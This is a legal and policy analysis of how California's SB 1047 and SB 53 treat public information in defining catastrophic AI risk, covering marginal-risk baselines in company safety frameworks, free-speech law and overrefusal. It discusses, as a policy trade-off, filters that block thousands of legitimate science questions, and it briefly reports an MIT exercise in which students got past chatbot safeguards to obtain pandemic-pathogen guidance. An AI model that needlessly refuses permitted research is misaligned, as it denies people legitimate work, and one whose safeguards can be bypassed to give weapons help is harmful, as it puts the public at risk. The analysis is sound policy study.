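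## What the AI system is compared with

A chatbot's answer can make a large difference to an attack even if it matches a public web page, or no difference even if it is unpublished, because the attacker had already worked it out. SB 53 treats availability and contribution separately, though people often conflate them. The exemption depends on whether the information is already public. The main definition of catastrophic risk, in the text that AGORA reproduces, depends on whether the developer's work on the model will "materially contribute" to the deaths or damage. The statute does not define that phrase, but it presumably means a significant contribution.

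The two conditions allow four combinations. The cases below are harmless stand-ins for help with a weapon.

| | The model made a significant difference | The model made little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Public in a similar form | A free online manual has a misleading title, so people searching for its subject never find it. The model gives a novice the key page almost word for word. | The model gives the melting point of beeswax. |
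| Not public | The model chooses a treatment plan from 12 papers, and a novice follows it. | The model suggests the same plan to a conservator who had already thought of it. |

The cases on the right need no exemption, because a risk to which the model does not materially contribute does not count as catastrophic. The exemption does not cover the plan that the novice follows, because nobody has published anything like it. The exemption changes the result only for the manual, where a public document exists but the model still made a difference.

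SB 1047 would rarely have exempted cases like the manual, because an ordinary person could not reasonably have found it. Information that passes the ordinary-person test is easy to get, so it seldom makes a significant difference to someone planning mass murder. A large amount of it might, since 400 answers that each take 15 minutes to find add up to 100 hours of searching, and a less persistent attacker might have given up. Apart from such cases, SB 1047's exemption would have made little difference, because the state already had to show that the model materially enabled the harm. SB 53's exemption matters much more, because it covers the manual however hard it is to find.

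Both laws exempt public information, though their wording implies that it can do serious damage. This counts against an argument a developer might make, that public information can never make a material contribution because the attacker could have had it anyway. The California Legislature excluded harms "caused or materially enabled by information" that was reasonably accessible, which would have been pointless if such information could never materially enable a harm. SB 53 likewise excludes a "foreseeable and material risk" from public information.

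The two laws also differ on models that work with other software. SB 1047's exclusion applied unless the covered model had significantly increased what the other software could do, while SB 53's applies unless the frontier model contributed significantly to the harm. Suppose a chatbot operates a specialist design program for someone who could not use it alone. The chatbot adds nothing to what the program can do for an expert, so its developer could have argued for the exclusion under SB 1047. That argument is much weaker under SB 53 if the novice would have made no progress without the chatbot.

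### How much help counts

Neither law quantifies material help. In an online discussion of SB 1047, a supporter who had checked the bill's terms with a law professor suggested that the harm must be one that would not have happened without the model. This is one person's reading, which no court has tested. Under it, a model that halved the cost of making a weapon probably would not count, because a determined terrorist would pay double, but one that cut the cost a hundredfold probably would. Advice that every human expert would refuse to give on moral grounds would probably count too.

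Suppose 200 people want a weapon that costs $2 million to make (the numbers are invented). Two of them have $2 million, one has $1.5 million, and 97 have between $20,000 and $1 million. Halving the cost raises the number who can afford the weapon from two to three, while cutting the cost to $20,000 raises it to 100. The supporter's intuition looks sound on these figures.

But if the person with $1.5 million carries out an attack, they could not have done it without the model, even though it only halved the cost. A judge hearing a case under SB 1047 would have looked at that one attacker's budget. A developer assessing a new model under SB 53 has to consider everyone who might use it, and a third possible attacker could be a material risk if an attack would kill thousands. Halving the cost may therefore matter under both laws.

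A strict reading of contribution is also awkward when two companies offer equally capable chatbots. Each can say that the attacker would have used the other's, so neither has contributed to the attack. Calvin wrote that the August 2024 amendments were not meant to override ordinary tort law, under which a developer is not responsible if access to its model didn't help. That leaves open whether a model "helped" when a rival's would have worked as well.

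Courts have faced a similar problem with fires. If two people carelessly start separate fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it, courts have generally held both responsible. The comparison is imperfect because the attacker used only one chatbot, but it suggests that a court would be reluctant to let each developer avoid liability by pointing to the other's chatbot.

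### Older models and posted answers

SB 1047 counted AI models as public sources unless they were covered models or derivatives of covered models. Suppose a new covered model recommends a coating for a statue. Nobody has published that recommendation, but an older free chatbot also gives it. If the older chatbot was not a covered model, because it was too small or cost too little to train, an ordinary person could reasonably have got the answer from it, so the new model's answer would have been exempt.

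One defender of the bill thought this made the exemption very wide. The defender argued that smaller models already made nearly all existing knowledge accessible to ordinary people, so a covered model would almost have to do new intellectual work before its developer could be liable. That argument is hard to reconcile with Calvin's example of an expert synthesis of virology papers, unless smaller models could not produce the synthesis. They may not have been able to in 2024, but the bill set no cutoff date for the models that counted.

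The exemption would also have widened as computing became cheaper, without any change in the law. The bill's $100 million threshold for covered models used market prices at the start of training and rose with inflation. Suppose a training run costs $160 million one year and prices then fall by half. A second company could train an identical model for $80 million, and that model would not be covered. If the company offered it free to everyone, its answers would become public sources for all the other developers, and more help would count as ordinary.

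SB 53 does not count any foundation model as a public source, whatever its size, cost or age, so the older chatbot does not make the recommendation exempt. The law defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A free tool that does one narrow job, such as predicting how a single protein folds, probably does not meet that definition, so a developer could still cite the tool's output as a public source.

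SB 53 excludes foundation models as *sources* of public information, but it puts no such limit on the phrase "materially contribute." A developer could therefore concede that its model's answer is not exempt but argue that the model contributed nothing, because the attacker could have asked a chatbot from two years earlier. If courts accept this argument, the ban on citing other models achieves much less than it seems to. A court might instead reason that legislators who refused to let developers use other models as an excuse in one part of the definition did not mean to allow it in another.

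An AI answer pasted into a web page still comes from a foundation model, so SB 53 should not exempt it. But the page may not mention a chatbot, and readers often can't tell from the text alone where it came from. Someone may also have changed the answer before publishing it. If a conservator tests a chatbot's recommended coating on a statue, waits two winters and publishes the results, the article is a human source. The chatbot's answer does not become a human source if the conservator only corrects its spelling, and many pages fall somewhere between these two cases.

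| Where else the answer appears | Exempt under SB 1047? | Exempt under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Free model too small or cheap to be covered | Yes | No |
| Another company's covered model | No | No |
| Web page with text copied from a small model | Yes, if an ordinary person could find it | Probably not |
| Web page with text copied from a covered model | Probably not | Probably not |
| Article by someone who tested a chatbot's idea | Yes, if an ordinary person could find and understand it | Yes, if the form is similar |

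In every row where the answer is not exempt, the developer can still dispute material contribution. The developer's evidence about public sources will get weaker as more of the web contains AI-written text. A page archived before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is much safer for a developer to cite than one from 2026.

### Three releases at 30 percent

Comparing each model with the one before it can hide a large change. Suppose 100 out of every 10,000 untrained people could complete a dangerous task without any AI model, and each of three releases increases the number by 30 percent. The number rises to 130, then 169, then about 220:

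100 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 = 219.7

Each release builds on the last, so the total increase is about 120 percent, rather than the 90 percent found by adding the three figures. If a company compares each release only with the one before and treats any increase below 50 percent as insignificant, none of the three counts, even though the increase from the start had already reached 69 percent after the second. After six such releases the number would be about 483, nearly five times the original.

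The same thing can happen when three different companies release the models. Each company can truthfully say that it added 30 percent to what was already on the market, and no company is responsible for the combined increase of 120 percent.

A fixed starting point solves this, but it can be unfair to the last company, which would be held responsible for the full 120 percent increase even though people could already use the two earlier models. If it cancelled its release, the number would stay at 169 rather than return to 100. Comparing a model with the current market is therefore reasonable when a company has to decide what one more release would change. This comparison works less well if the earlier models disappear or their developers improve the safeguards. It is also a poor excuse for a company that made the earlier models itself.

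OpenAI compared a new model with existing ones in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Its researchers first trained versions to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user might achieve. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* compares these versions with other open and closed models. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level for biological risk. This is useful evidence about what the release added, but it can't show how much all the models together had added since 2021.

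### Choosing a year

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a fixed baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the High level for biology and chemistry if, compared with that baseline, it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. A novice here is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which SB 1047's ordinary person might not have. Because the baseline stays at 2021, before ChatGPT existed, gains accumulate across releases. Three releases that each improve on the previous one by 30 percent would count as a total gain of about 120 percent.

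The framework also applies only to "net new" risks, which are outcomes that the same kind of attacker could not achieve on the same scale, or for the same cost, with existing tools. A model that halved the price of a weapon might therefore qualify, even though the supporter of SB 1047 thought it probably would not count under that bill.

The 2021 baseline also affects how OpenAI treats new science. A paper from 2025 is public, so a close copy of it is exempt under SB 53. But if the baseline covers publications as well as software, a model's explanation of the paper is help that nobody could get in 2021.

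OpenAI uses the 2021 baseline to determine whether a model is dangerous, but it can consider other developers' current models when deciding how strong its safeguards must be. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protections, OpenAI may relax its own. To do so, it must confirm that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

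These rules may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a new version in August 2026 because most of the framework dated from 2023 and no longer suited its systems. The company still used the old thresholds on September 1, when it classified its Astra model as "Critical" for cybersecurity.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make and use known types of weapon. The first has no stated baseline. The second covers new types of weapon, and a model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. According to a footnote, "otherwise"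 means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. That baseline includes GPT-4, which OpenAI's 2021 baseline leaves out. If the first of the three 30 percent releases came out in 2023, the total increase would be 69 percent under Anthropic's baseline, instead of 120 percent.

Neither threshold depends on whether the information is already in print. Anthropic compares the model with specialists, who are scarce even when all the papers they read are public. Anthropic states that the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense and that separate documents deal with the legal definition, so the policy does not show how the company applies SB 53's exemption.

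Anthropic has also changed how much weight it gives to what other companies do. Until February 2026 it promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now argues that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society, and that the world might be less safe if careful companies stopped while careless ones continued. It therefore separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that the company still promises certain minimum protections at its chemical and biological thresholds regardless of what competitors do.

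Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose severe risks without further precautions. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels, which require some assessment and protection once a risk is significant but not yet critical, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the change. A fixed level can reveal gradual progress that comparisons between successive releases would miss. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that Helen King, the company's vice president of responsibility, said in July that its models had not yet reached the critical level for biology.

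Meta's framework from early 2025 required the company to ask whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Taken literally, this test is hard to meet, because a model cannot uniquely enable something that a competitor's model also makes possible. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its criteria, but OpenAI's 2021 baseline avoids this result.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes the risk involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the harm they can do. This covers skilled attackers as well as beginners. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, focused on beginners. It defined one group of powerful models partly by whether they could substantially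 lower the barrier for non-experts to make or use these weapons.

| Text | Whose abilities matter | What the model is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, known threats | People with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background | Not stated |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-funded team | The best AI models of 2023 |
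| EU Code of Practice | Malicious actors of any kind | Not stated |
| 2023 executive order (revoked) | Non-experts | Not stated |
| SB 53's exemption | Not stated | Public sources other than foundation models |

The company policies specify a kind of person and what that person can do, while SB 53's exemption specifies only a type of source. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold by making public papers usable by novices, even if SB 53 exempts some of the same answers.

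### What a full comparison requires

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method for measuring marginal risk, the idea that later influenced California's working group. They wrote about open models, which anyone can download, and defined marginal risk as what these add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Their method has six steps:

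1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Work out how much risk exists without the model.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Find evidence of how much the model adds to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

SB 53's exemption addresses only a small part of the existing risk, which is whether the information exists without the model. It leaves out how many attackers could use the information and what would stop them.

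Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found six of them incomplete. The study on biological weapons did not analyze the existing risk, what the model added to it, or how people might respond. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it can't show on its own that open models increase the risk. It can't show that the risk is negligible either, so a developer could not use the gaps as proof that its model is safe.

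People with editing skills have long been able to use Photoshop to make fake sexual images of others without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues still judged that open image models added considerable risk, because people without those skills could use them and could adapt them to a particular victim. Checking only whether such images could already be made would have missed this added risk.

They reached a different conclusion about software that finds security flaws, rating the added risk as low in early 2024. Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws, defenders could use the same tools to repair their systems, and there was no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for this purpose. By September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding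 each step. Astra is not an open model, so this does not prove the earlier rating wrong, but that rating is not a reliable guide to current models.

For biological weapons, the uplift trials supply some of the evidence that was missing in 2024, but only for part of the fourth step. They do not measure how many people would attempt an attack, or whether suppliers and police would stop them. For example, the organisers of the largest laboratory trial provided the materials, so no participant had to get past a supplier who checks orders. The risk that an uplift adds also depends on how well suppliers and police stop attacks and how many people are already close to succeeding, so a small uplift could add more risk than a large one.

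Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method provides no way to weigh a model's benefits against the risk it adds, and that it does not cover dangers nobody has thought of. The method also leaves open what the model is compared with. Two analysts could complete all six steps for the same model and reach opposite conclusions if one compared it with the search engines of 2021 and the other with the free chatbots of 2026.

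## The case for exempting public information and the case against

A good comparison can show how much a model helps an attacker. Legislators must still decide whether to hold the developer responsible for that help when it was based on information that was already public.

Most of the arguments date from 2024 and concern SB 1047. In their letters about the bill, companies, campaigners and members of Congress mostly argued over who is responsible for misuse in general, and said little about the exemption. Their reasoning is still relevant to it, though some of that reasoning is weaker against SB 53, which is mainly a disclosure law.

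### Facts that anyone can look up

The simplest argument for a broad exemption is that repeating a public fact adds no harm, so a catastrophe law should focus on answers that do.

This argument for the exemption depends on the attacker being able to find the fact without the model. That is a safe assumption for a fact in an encyclopedia but a poor one for a fact in a paper that only specialists know about. A broad exemption covers both, so the argument justifies only part of the exemption.

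Bomb-making manuals offer some evidence. After the 1993 World Trade Center and 1995 Oklahoma City bombings, Congress told the Attorney General to study how easily people could get such instructions. In April 1997, the Justice Department concluded that the instructions were widespread, even in the Library of Congress, and that people frequently used them to plan crimes, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *Report on the Availability of Bombmaking Information* (2013), which reprints part of the department's findings. Public information had contributed to harm, but this doesn't show that one more copy would have led to more bombings, since would-be bombers could already get instructions from many sources.

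### The biology teacher on YouTube

Another argument is that the law should treat AI models like teachers and libraries, which aren't normally held responsible for how people use the knowledge they provide. In an online discussion of SB 1047, a critic imagined a brilliant biology teacher who posts videos on YouTube. The videos help many students, and some viewers found companies, but one uses what he learned to make a weapon and kills people. Free-speech norms protect the teacher. The critic argued that if an AI model explained biology equally well, with the same benefits and the same single attack, a law like SB 1047 would make its developer liable. The critic thought this made no sense and compared it to tolerating deaths from coal pollution while holding nuclear plants to absurd standards.

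A defender of the bill replied that a chatbot is more like a private tutor than a series of videos. If a student asked a tutor for help designing a biological weapon and then for a plan to release it, and the tutor gave step-by-step instructions both times, a court would punish the tutor, however much good the other lessons had done. The defender also doubted that any untrained person had ever carried out a large-scale attack with such weapons without expert help, although excellent videos have been free for years. If such attacks began once chatbots became good tutors, it would be hard to argue that the videos had been just as useful.

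The reply is convincing when the student admits the purpose. But a careful attacker would ask only what an honest student might ask, and a tutor deceived this way would not be an accomplice. The developer is even further removed, since nobody at the company may ever read the conversation. However, a popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, compared with perhaps 30 students for a tutor, so its developer can expect a few of them to be dangerous without knowing which.

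Comparing developers to teachers also doesn't support an exemption for public information. A tutor who knowingly helps a poisoner is an accomplice even if every fact comes from a school textbook, but innocently mentioning an unpublished result doesn't make a tutor an accomplice. If the law treated developers like teachers, their liability would depend on what they knew or intended, and it would hardly matter whether the information was in print.

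Search engines differ because Section 230 protects them by statute. Calvin told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in August 2024 that software companies tend to infer from that protection that nobody can sue them. He pointed out that the common law, which judges develop case by case, has no rule that excuses a harm because a computer caused it. Like a search engine, a model passes on other people's words when it quotes a web page, but it produces its own text when it combines twelve papers into a plan.

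### Laptops and the ability to refuse

Critics of SB 1047 often compared AI models with general-purpose tools. *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, objected that the bill might make builders of large models liable for what others do with them. The startup investor Y Combinator made the same complaint, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2024), a civil liberties group, wrote that developers can take steps to make models safe but "cannot control the actions of the people who use their models".

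In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a research institute, imagined a law from around 1984, the year the Macintosh went on sale, that made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm people did with a computer. He thought everyone would admit that the computing industry would be worse today with such a law.

Ball's imaginary law is much harsher than SB 1047, under which a developer that took reasonable care would not have been liable. He also conceded that if models became dangerous enough, something like the amended bill would be among the lightest responses. He saw no sign of such danger in August 2024 but promised to update his views if evidence appeared. His objection was partly about timing, and there is now much more evidence about models' knowledge of biology.

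In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic accepted the laptop comparison but rejected its conclusion. It argued that developers, unlike laptop makers, can train their product to refuse requests, and so have a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic uses of their models and take reasonable measures against them. A developer would share liability for a catastrophe if weaknesses in its safety plan had materially contributed to it, even if someone else had launched the attack.

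A strong argument against a broad exemption is that the developer's duty comes from its ability to prevent harm, and a model can refuse to recite a published protocol just as it can refuse to invent a new one.

Refusal has limits, though, because harmful and harmless requests can look the same. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's letter quotes an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in which a phishing email simply mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to open an attachment. The danger is in the attachment, which isn't part of the model's input, so a model can refuse to write phishing emails only if it refuses to write emails at all. Similarly, a student and an attacker would ask many questions about laboratory work in the same words. But it is hard to disguise the purpose of a request for a complete plan to make a dangerous virus. Training a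 model to refuse should therefore work best for complete plans and worst for isolated facts, which are also the easiest to justify exempting.

It works less well for models that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation as saying that open-source developers would "assume indefinite liability" for hostile retraining. In a letter from House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren predicted that developers would therefore stop releasing open models, on which many small companies depend. A broad exemption would reduce that pressure slightly, because the developer would not be liable for public facts that a retrained model repeated, but it could still be liable for plans that the model assembled.

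### What US speech law protects

Another argument for the exemption is that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects people who publish lawfully obtained facts, even if they can foresee misuse. If a chatbot's answers count as publishing facts, a law that punishes a developer for those answers may punish protected speech unless it exempts public information.

The Justice Department's 1997 report concluded that the First Amendment protects general advocacy of crime unless the speaker intends to provoke imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The amendment also protects people who publish facts without a criminal purpose, and several courts have rejected claims from people who were hurt while following how-to instructions. But it offers little protection to someone who uses words to help with a crime. The department gave the example of a person who explains in October how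 to cheat on a tax return due in April. The delay doesn't matter, because the teacher is helping to commit the fraud.

By the same logic, the government could clearly prosecute someone who teaches a particular student to make bombs, intending the student to use the lesson to commit a crime. The department was more hesitant about people who publish instructions to help unknown readers commit crimes. It thought the government could punish them, but warned that their purpose might be hard to prove.

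Congress had asked for the report instead of passing a ban proposed by Senator Dianne Feinstein, but it enacted her proposal in 1999. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains that the law, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), makes it a crime to teach or distribute information about making or using explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction if the speaker intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one. The law contains no exception for public information, although the Justice Department had told Congress that such material was widely available. Librarians and chemistry teachers who hand over a dangerous book don't break the law, because they have no criminal intent or knowledge.

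#### A manual for hit men

In 1993 a contract killer named James Perry murdered three people after reading a manual for hit men. The victims' families sued its publisher, Paladin Enterprises. For the purposes of the case, Paladin accepted that it had intended criminals to use the manual and had helped Perry. It argued that the First Amendment still protected it completely, and the trial judge agreed.

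The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision. Luttig (1997) wrote for the court in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc* that the First Amendment does not shield a speaker whose purpose is to help someone commit a crime, even if the speaker addresses a wide audience. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *Murder By the Book* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal and that the case moved towards trial.

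Luttig also cautioned that, to avoid discouraging innocent speech, the First Amendment might sometimes prevent liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that somebody could misuse information. He then answered media companies that feared lawsuits over copycat crimes (*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, edited by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013). A broadcaster who depicts a murder does not intend viewers to commit one, he wrote, so such cases would be very different from Paladin's.

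#### Applying this to a developer

AI developers are more like the broadcaster than Paladin, because they don't want customers to build weapons. The federal statute would rarely apply to them, since a company seldom knows what a particular user is planning, though it might if its staff read a suspicious conversation and let the user carry on. SB 1047 required reasonable care and did not require intent, so a developer could have relied on Luttig's caution.

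| What the speaker does | Does the First Amendment protect the speaker? |
|---|---|
| Publishes lawfully obtained facts, which a reader foreseeably misuses | Usually |
| Publishes instructions in order to help unknown readers commit crimes | Probably not |
| Teaches a particular person, intending a crime | No |
| Carelessly offers a chatbot that helps an attacker | Unsettled |

The last row is unsettled partly because it is unclear whether a chatbot's answers are its developer's speech. Luttig cited an earlier case in which the court found a computer program for recording and analysing illegal bets "too instrumental in and intertwined with" the crime for the First Amendment to protect its distributors. A model that plans an attack for one user is more like that program than like a book. But the distributors' convictions included conspiracy, which requires intent, so the case doesn't settle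 how the First Amendment applies to a merely careless developer.

Speech law therefore gives developers a good argument against liability for carelessness, but only a modest one for the public-information exemption. Someone who lawfully discovers a new fact also has a right to publish it, so constitutional protection does not depend on whether the information was already public. The argument is weaker still under SB 53, which does not penalise any answer a model gives. Requiring companies to publish safety plans raises a different constitutional question, about compelled speech, which exempting public information does little to resolve.

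### A rule that companies can apply

Developers also want a rule they can apply before releasing a model. An exemption for anything published would be easier to apply than the ordinary-person test, because a company would only have to find a matching document. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that if few people understand how to comply with a law, only the richest companies will manage it.

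Supporters of SB 1047 accepted some vagueness to keep the bill flexible. In Labenz's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, a podcast discussion, Calvin called the vagueness of the bill's reasonable-care standard "both a bug and a feature". A flexible standard can become more demanding as safety methods improve. This argument supports the duty of care better than it supports a vague exemption, because better safety methods do not help a company decide who counts as an ordinary person.

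But a broad exemption would leave the main source of uncertainty in place. Lofgren complained in her letter that there were no standard tests to establish with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm. The exemption would give a company fewer answers to assess, but the company would still face that problem for every answer without a public match.

### Blocking legitimate science

Fear of liability could lead developers to make their models refuse too much. Suppose a chatbot receives a million questions about virology, ten of them from people planning harm (the numbers are invented). Its developer installs a filter that stops nine of the ten but also blocks 2 percent of the legitimate questions, or about 20,000. The filter then blocks roughly 2,200 legitimate questions for every harmful one it stops.

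A narrow exemption would put most of this burden on scientists. An ordinary-person test exempts school-level biology but not most specialist papers, so a nervous developer would block the questions researchers most need to ask. Supporters of a narrow exemption have to accept that it would hinder research. That may still be justified if the ten harmful questions could lead to a pandemic, but not if the attackers could easily get the same answers elsewhere.

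However, the exemption does not reliably stop companies from refusing researchers' questions. SB 53 has a fairly broad exemption and does not penalise dangerous answers, yet Anthropic still restricts what its general-release models say about biology. A company may refuse because it fears a lawsuit under ordinary negligence law, bad publicity or an actual attack, and an exemption in a disclosure law prevents none of these. Researchers would gain more from a system that verifies their identity and gives them a less restricted model.

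### How much of the law would remain

The main argument against a broad exemption is that it could defeat most of the law's purpose, since most of the information models can provide about weapons has some public source.

In its September 2025 analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection illustrated the biological danger with a classroom exercise at MIT. Students explored whether chatbots could help people without specialised training make a dangerous virus. Within an hour, they had got past the chatbots' safeguards and obtained a list of four potential pandemic pathogens, along with detailed guidance. Much of that material was probably already in print, and no comparison group tried the exercise with only the internet. A developer could therefore argue that the exemption covers the committee's own example.

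For chemical weapons, the committee described a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-design system to favour toxic molecules. It generated 40,000 candidates within six hours, some of them new. The exemption would not cover the new molecules, but SB 53 applies only to general-purpose models, and this system was a specialist tool. If the exemption is read broadly, the law might therefore apply to neither of the committee's weapons examples.

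A developer could reply that no judge would read the exemption that broadly. This is probably right, because such a reading would leave "expert-level assistance" with very little meaning. But companies apply the exemption before any judge does, and the public may never learn which risks they left out, so a broad reading could become normal practice without any court approving it.

Opponents also object that publication does not give most people access. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices with only the internet answered about 5% of questions correctly, which suggests that the public did not already have the answers. Defenders of a broad exemption can respond that science depends on open publication, and that a paper shouldn't become less public because it is difficult. But a narrower exemption would not restrict publication. It would only require a company to consider what happens when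 its product makes a paper usable for millions of people who could not have understood it on their own.

### A reward for publishing

If public information is exempt, anyone can make an answer exempt by publishing it. One participant in the online debate about SB 1047 concluded that people ought to explain potentially harmful science so clearly that any ordinary person would understand it. Publishing such explanations would have protected developers under that bill, but it might also have helped attackers.

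The incentive to publish depends on how the law defines access. Under SB 53, an obscure technical article can be enough for the exemption if it is similar enough in form to the model's answer. Under SB 1047, the publisher would have had to make the information easy for ordinary people to get. That test exempts fewer risks, but it gives people who want to get around the law a reason to publish in a more dangerous way.

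A large developer is unlikely to publish a weapons plan deliberately to avoid reporting a risk, because that would expose it to a scandal and to lawsuits costing far more than SB 53's penalties. It seems more likely that a company that finds a hazardous page while checking its model's answers would leave the page online, because the page is its evidence that the answer is exempt. If the website took the page down, the company might have a new risk to report.

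Legislators could remove most of the incentive by counting only sources that existed before the company began training the model and excluding anything the company published or paid for. SB 53 contains neither condition, although its rule against citing foundation models stops developers from using AI output this way.

### Exempting whatever an expert could supply

Some critics of SB 1047 wanted an even wider exemption. One proposed online that a model should be allowed to provide any information that is public or that a human expert could obtain. The critic reasoned that people already write computer viruses, so a model should be allowed to write them too. In the critic's view, the law should address things that no expert can do, such as designing a new biological virus from scratch.

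One objection to the exemption is that experts are scarce and expensive, and many would refuse to help with an attack. One participant in the debate noted that people charge far more to write a computer virus than a model costs to run. A critic replied that experts also charge more for useful work, so cheap expertise has benefits as well as dangers. That is true, but a model can provide those benefits without helping with attacks. A commenter on *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, an online analysis of the bill, compared a model that does help to an employment agency advertising brilliant staff who will do anything, including commit crimes. The police would take an interest in the agency, even though each of its employees was only as capable as experts elsewhere.

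The proposal would conflict with the phrase "expert-level assistance" in SB 53, as would counting hired experts as public sources. The proposal would exempt the expert synthesis of virology papers that worried Calvin.

The critic offered a narrower version limited to cyber risks, arguing that companies should secure their software, perhaps with the help of AI, and should not expect to sue a developer when a model breaks it. This version is stronger, because a company can often fix a program within days and send the fix to every customer, whereas nobody can update human immune systems that quickly. But hospitals and power companies often run old software that they cannot easily replace, and models have become much better at finding flaws since the critic wrote in 2024. The change would also make little difference to SB 53, which already leaves out models that only advise a human hacker. It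 would matter more under the FRONTIER Act draft, which adds cyber weapons to the list.

### Relying on causation alone

Legislators could instead delete the exemption and rely on the requirement that a model materially contribute to the harm. Another online commenter proposed something close to this for SB 1047: a duty to ensure that releasing a model would not make hazardous capabilities significantly easier to acquire. The bill's March 2024 text had used a similar test.

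Deleting the exemption from SB 53 would add only cases like the manual with the misleading title, where the information is public but the model still makes a difference. Trivial answers would stay outside the law. Nobody would have to compare the form of two texts or define an ordinary person, and publishing a document would help a developer only if it made the model less important.

However, developers would lose a quick way to set aside trivial answers. Finding a matching web page takes minutes, while a trial of what people can do without the model may take months, and even the largest laboratory trial so far was consistent with a wide range of effects. Companies already make similar judgements under their own safety policies, but under a legal duty they would have more to fear from getting one wrong.

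A legislature could reduce this burden by presuming that the model contributed little if the company showed that a simple search led to the same information in a form untrained people could follow. The state could still rebut this, for instance with a transcript showing that the attacker had searched for weeks and failed. The presumption would preserve the useful part of the exemption, though legislators would have to define a simple search.

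### Controlling physical materials instead

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two California Democrats in the US House of Representatives, argued in a letter to the speaker of the state assembly that the country should instead use federal rules to control the physical tools needed to make these weapons. They wrote that a California law would not stop someone from releasing a model in another state, and that Californians could then download it. They added that robust controls already existed for many of the physical threats.

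Under this approach, a supplier who refuses to sell a dangerous item stops the buyer, whether the plan came from a chatbot, a library or the buyer's own training in virology. The approach therefore works against specialists, whom an ordinary-person test largely leaves out, and it raises few free-speech questions. If the sceptics are right that practical obstacles have protected the public better than scarce information has, strengthening those obstacles makes sense.

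Controls on materials can't replace the AI laws entirely, because a cyberattack needs no controlled material and ordinary laboratories use much of the equipment an attacker would want. Information can also help an attacker get around the controls. In the MIT exercise, the chatbots explained how to find DNA suppliers that might not screen their orders. A developer that exempted such answers as public would fail to count a risk that better screening is meant to reduce.

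Legislators can regulate both materials and information. Congress did so for explosives in a single section of federal law. Section 842 requires dealers to have a licence, and its subsection (p) forbids teaching people to make a bomb for a violent crime.
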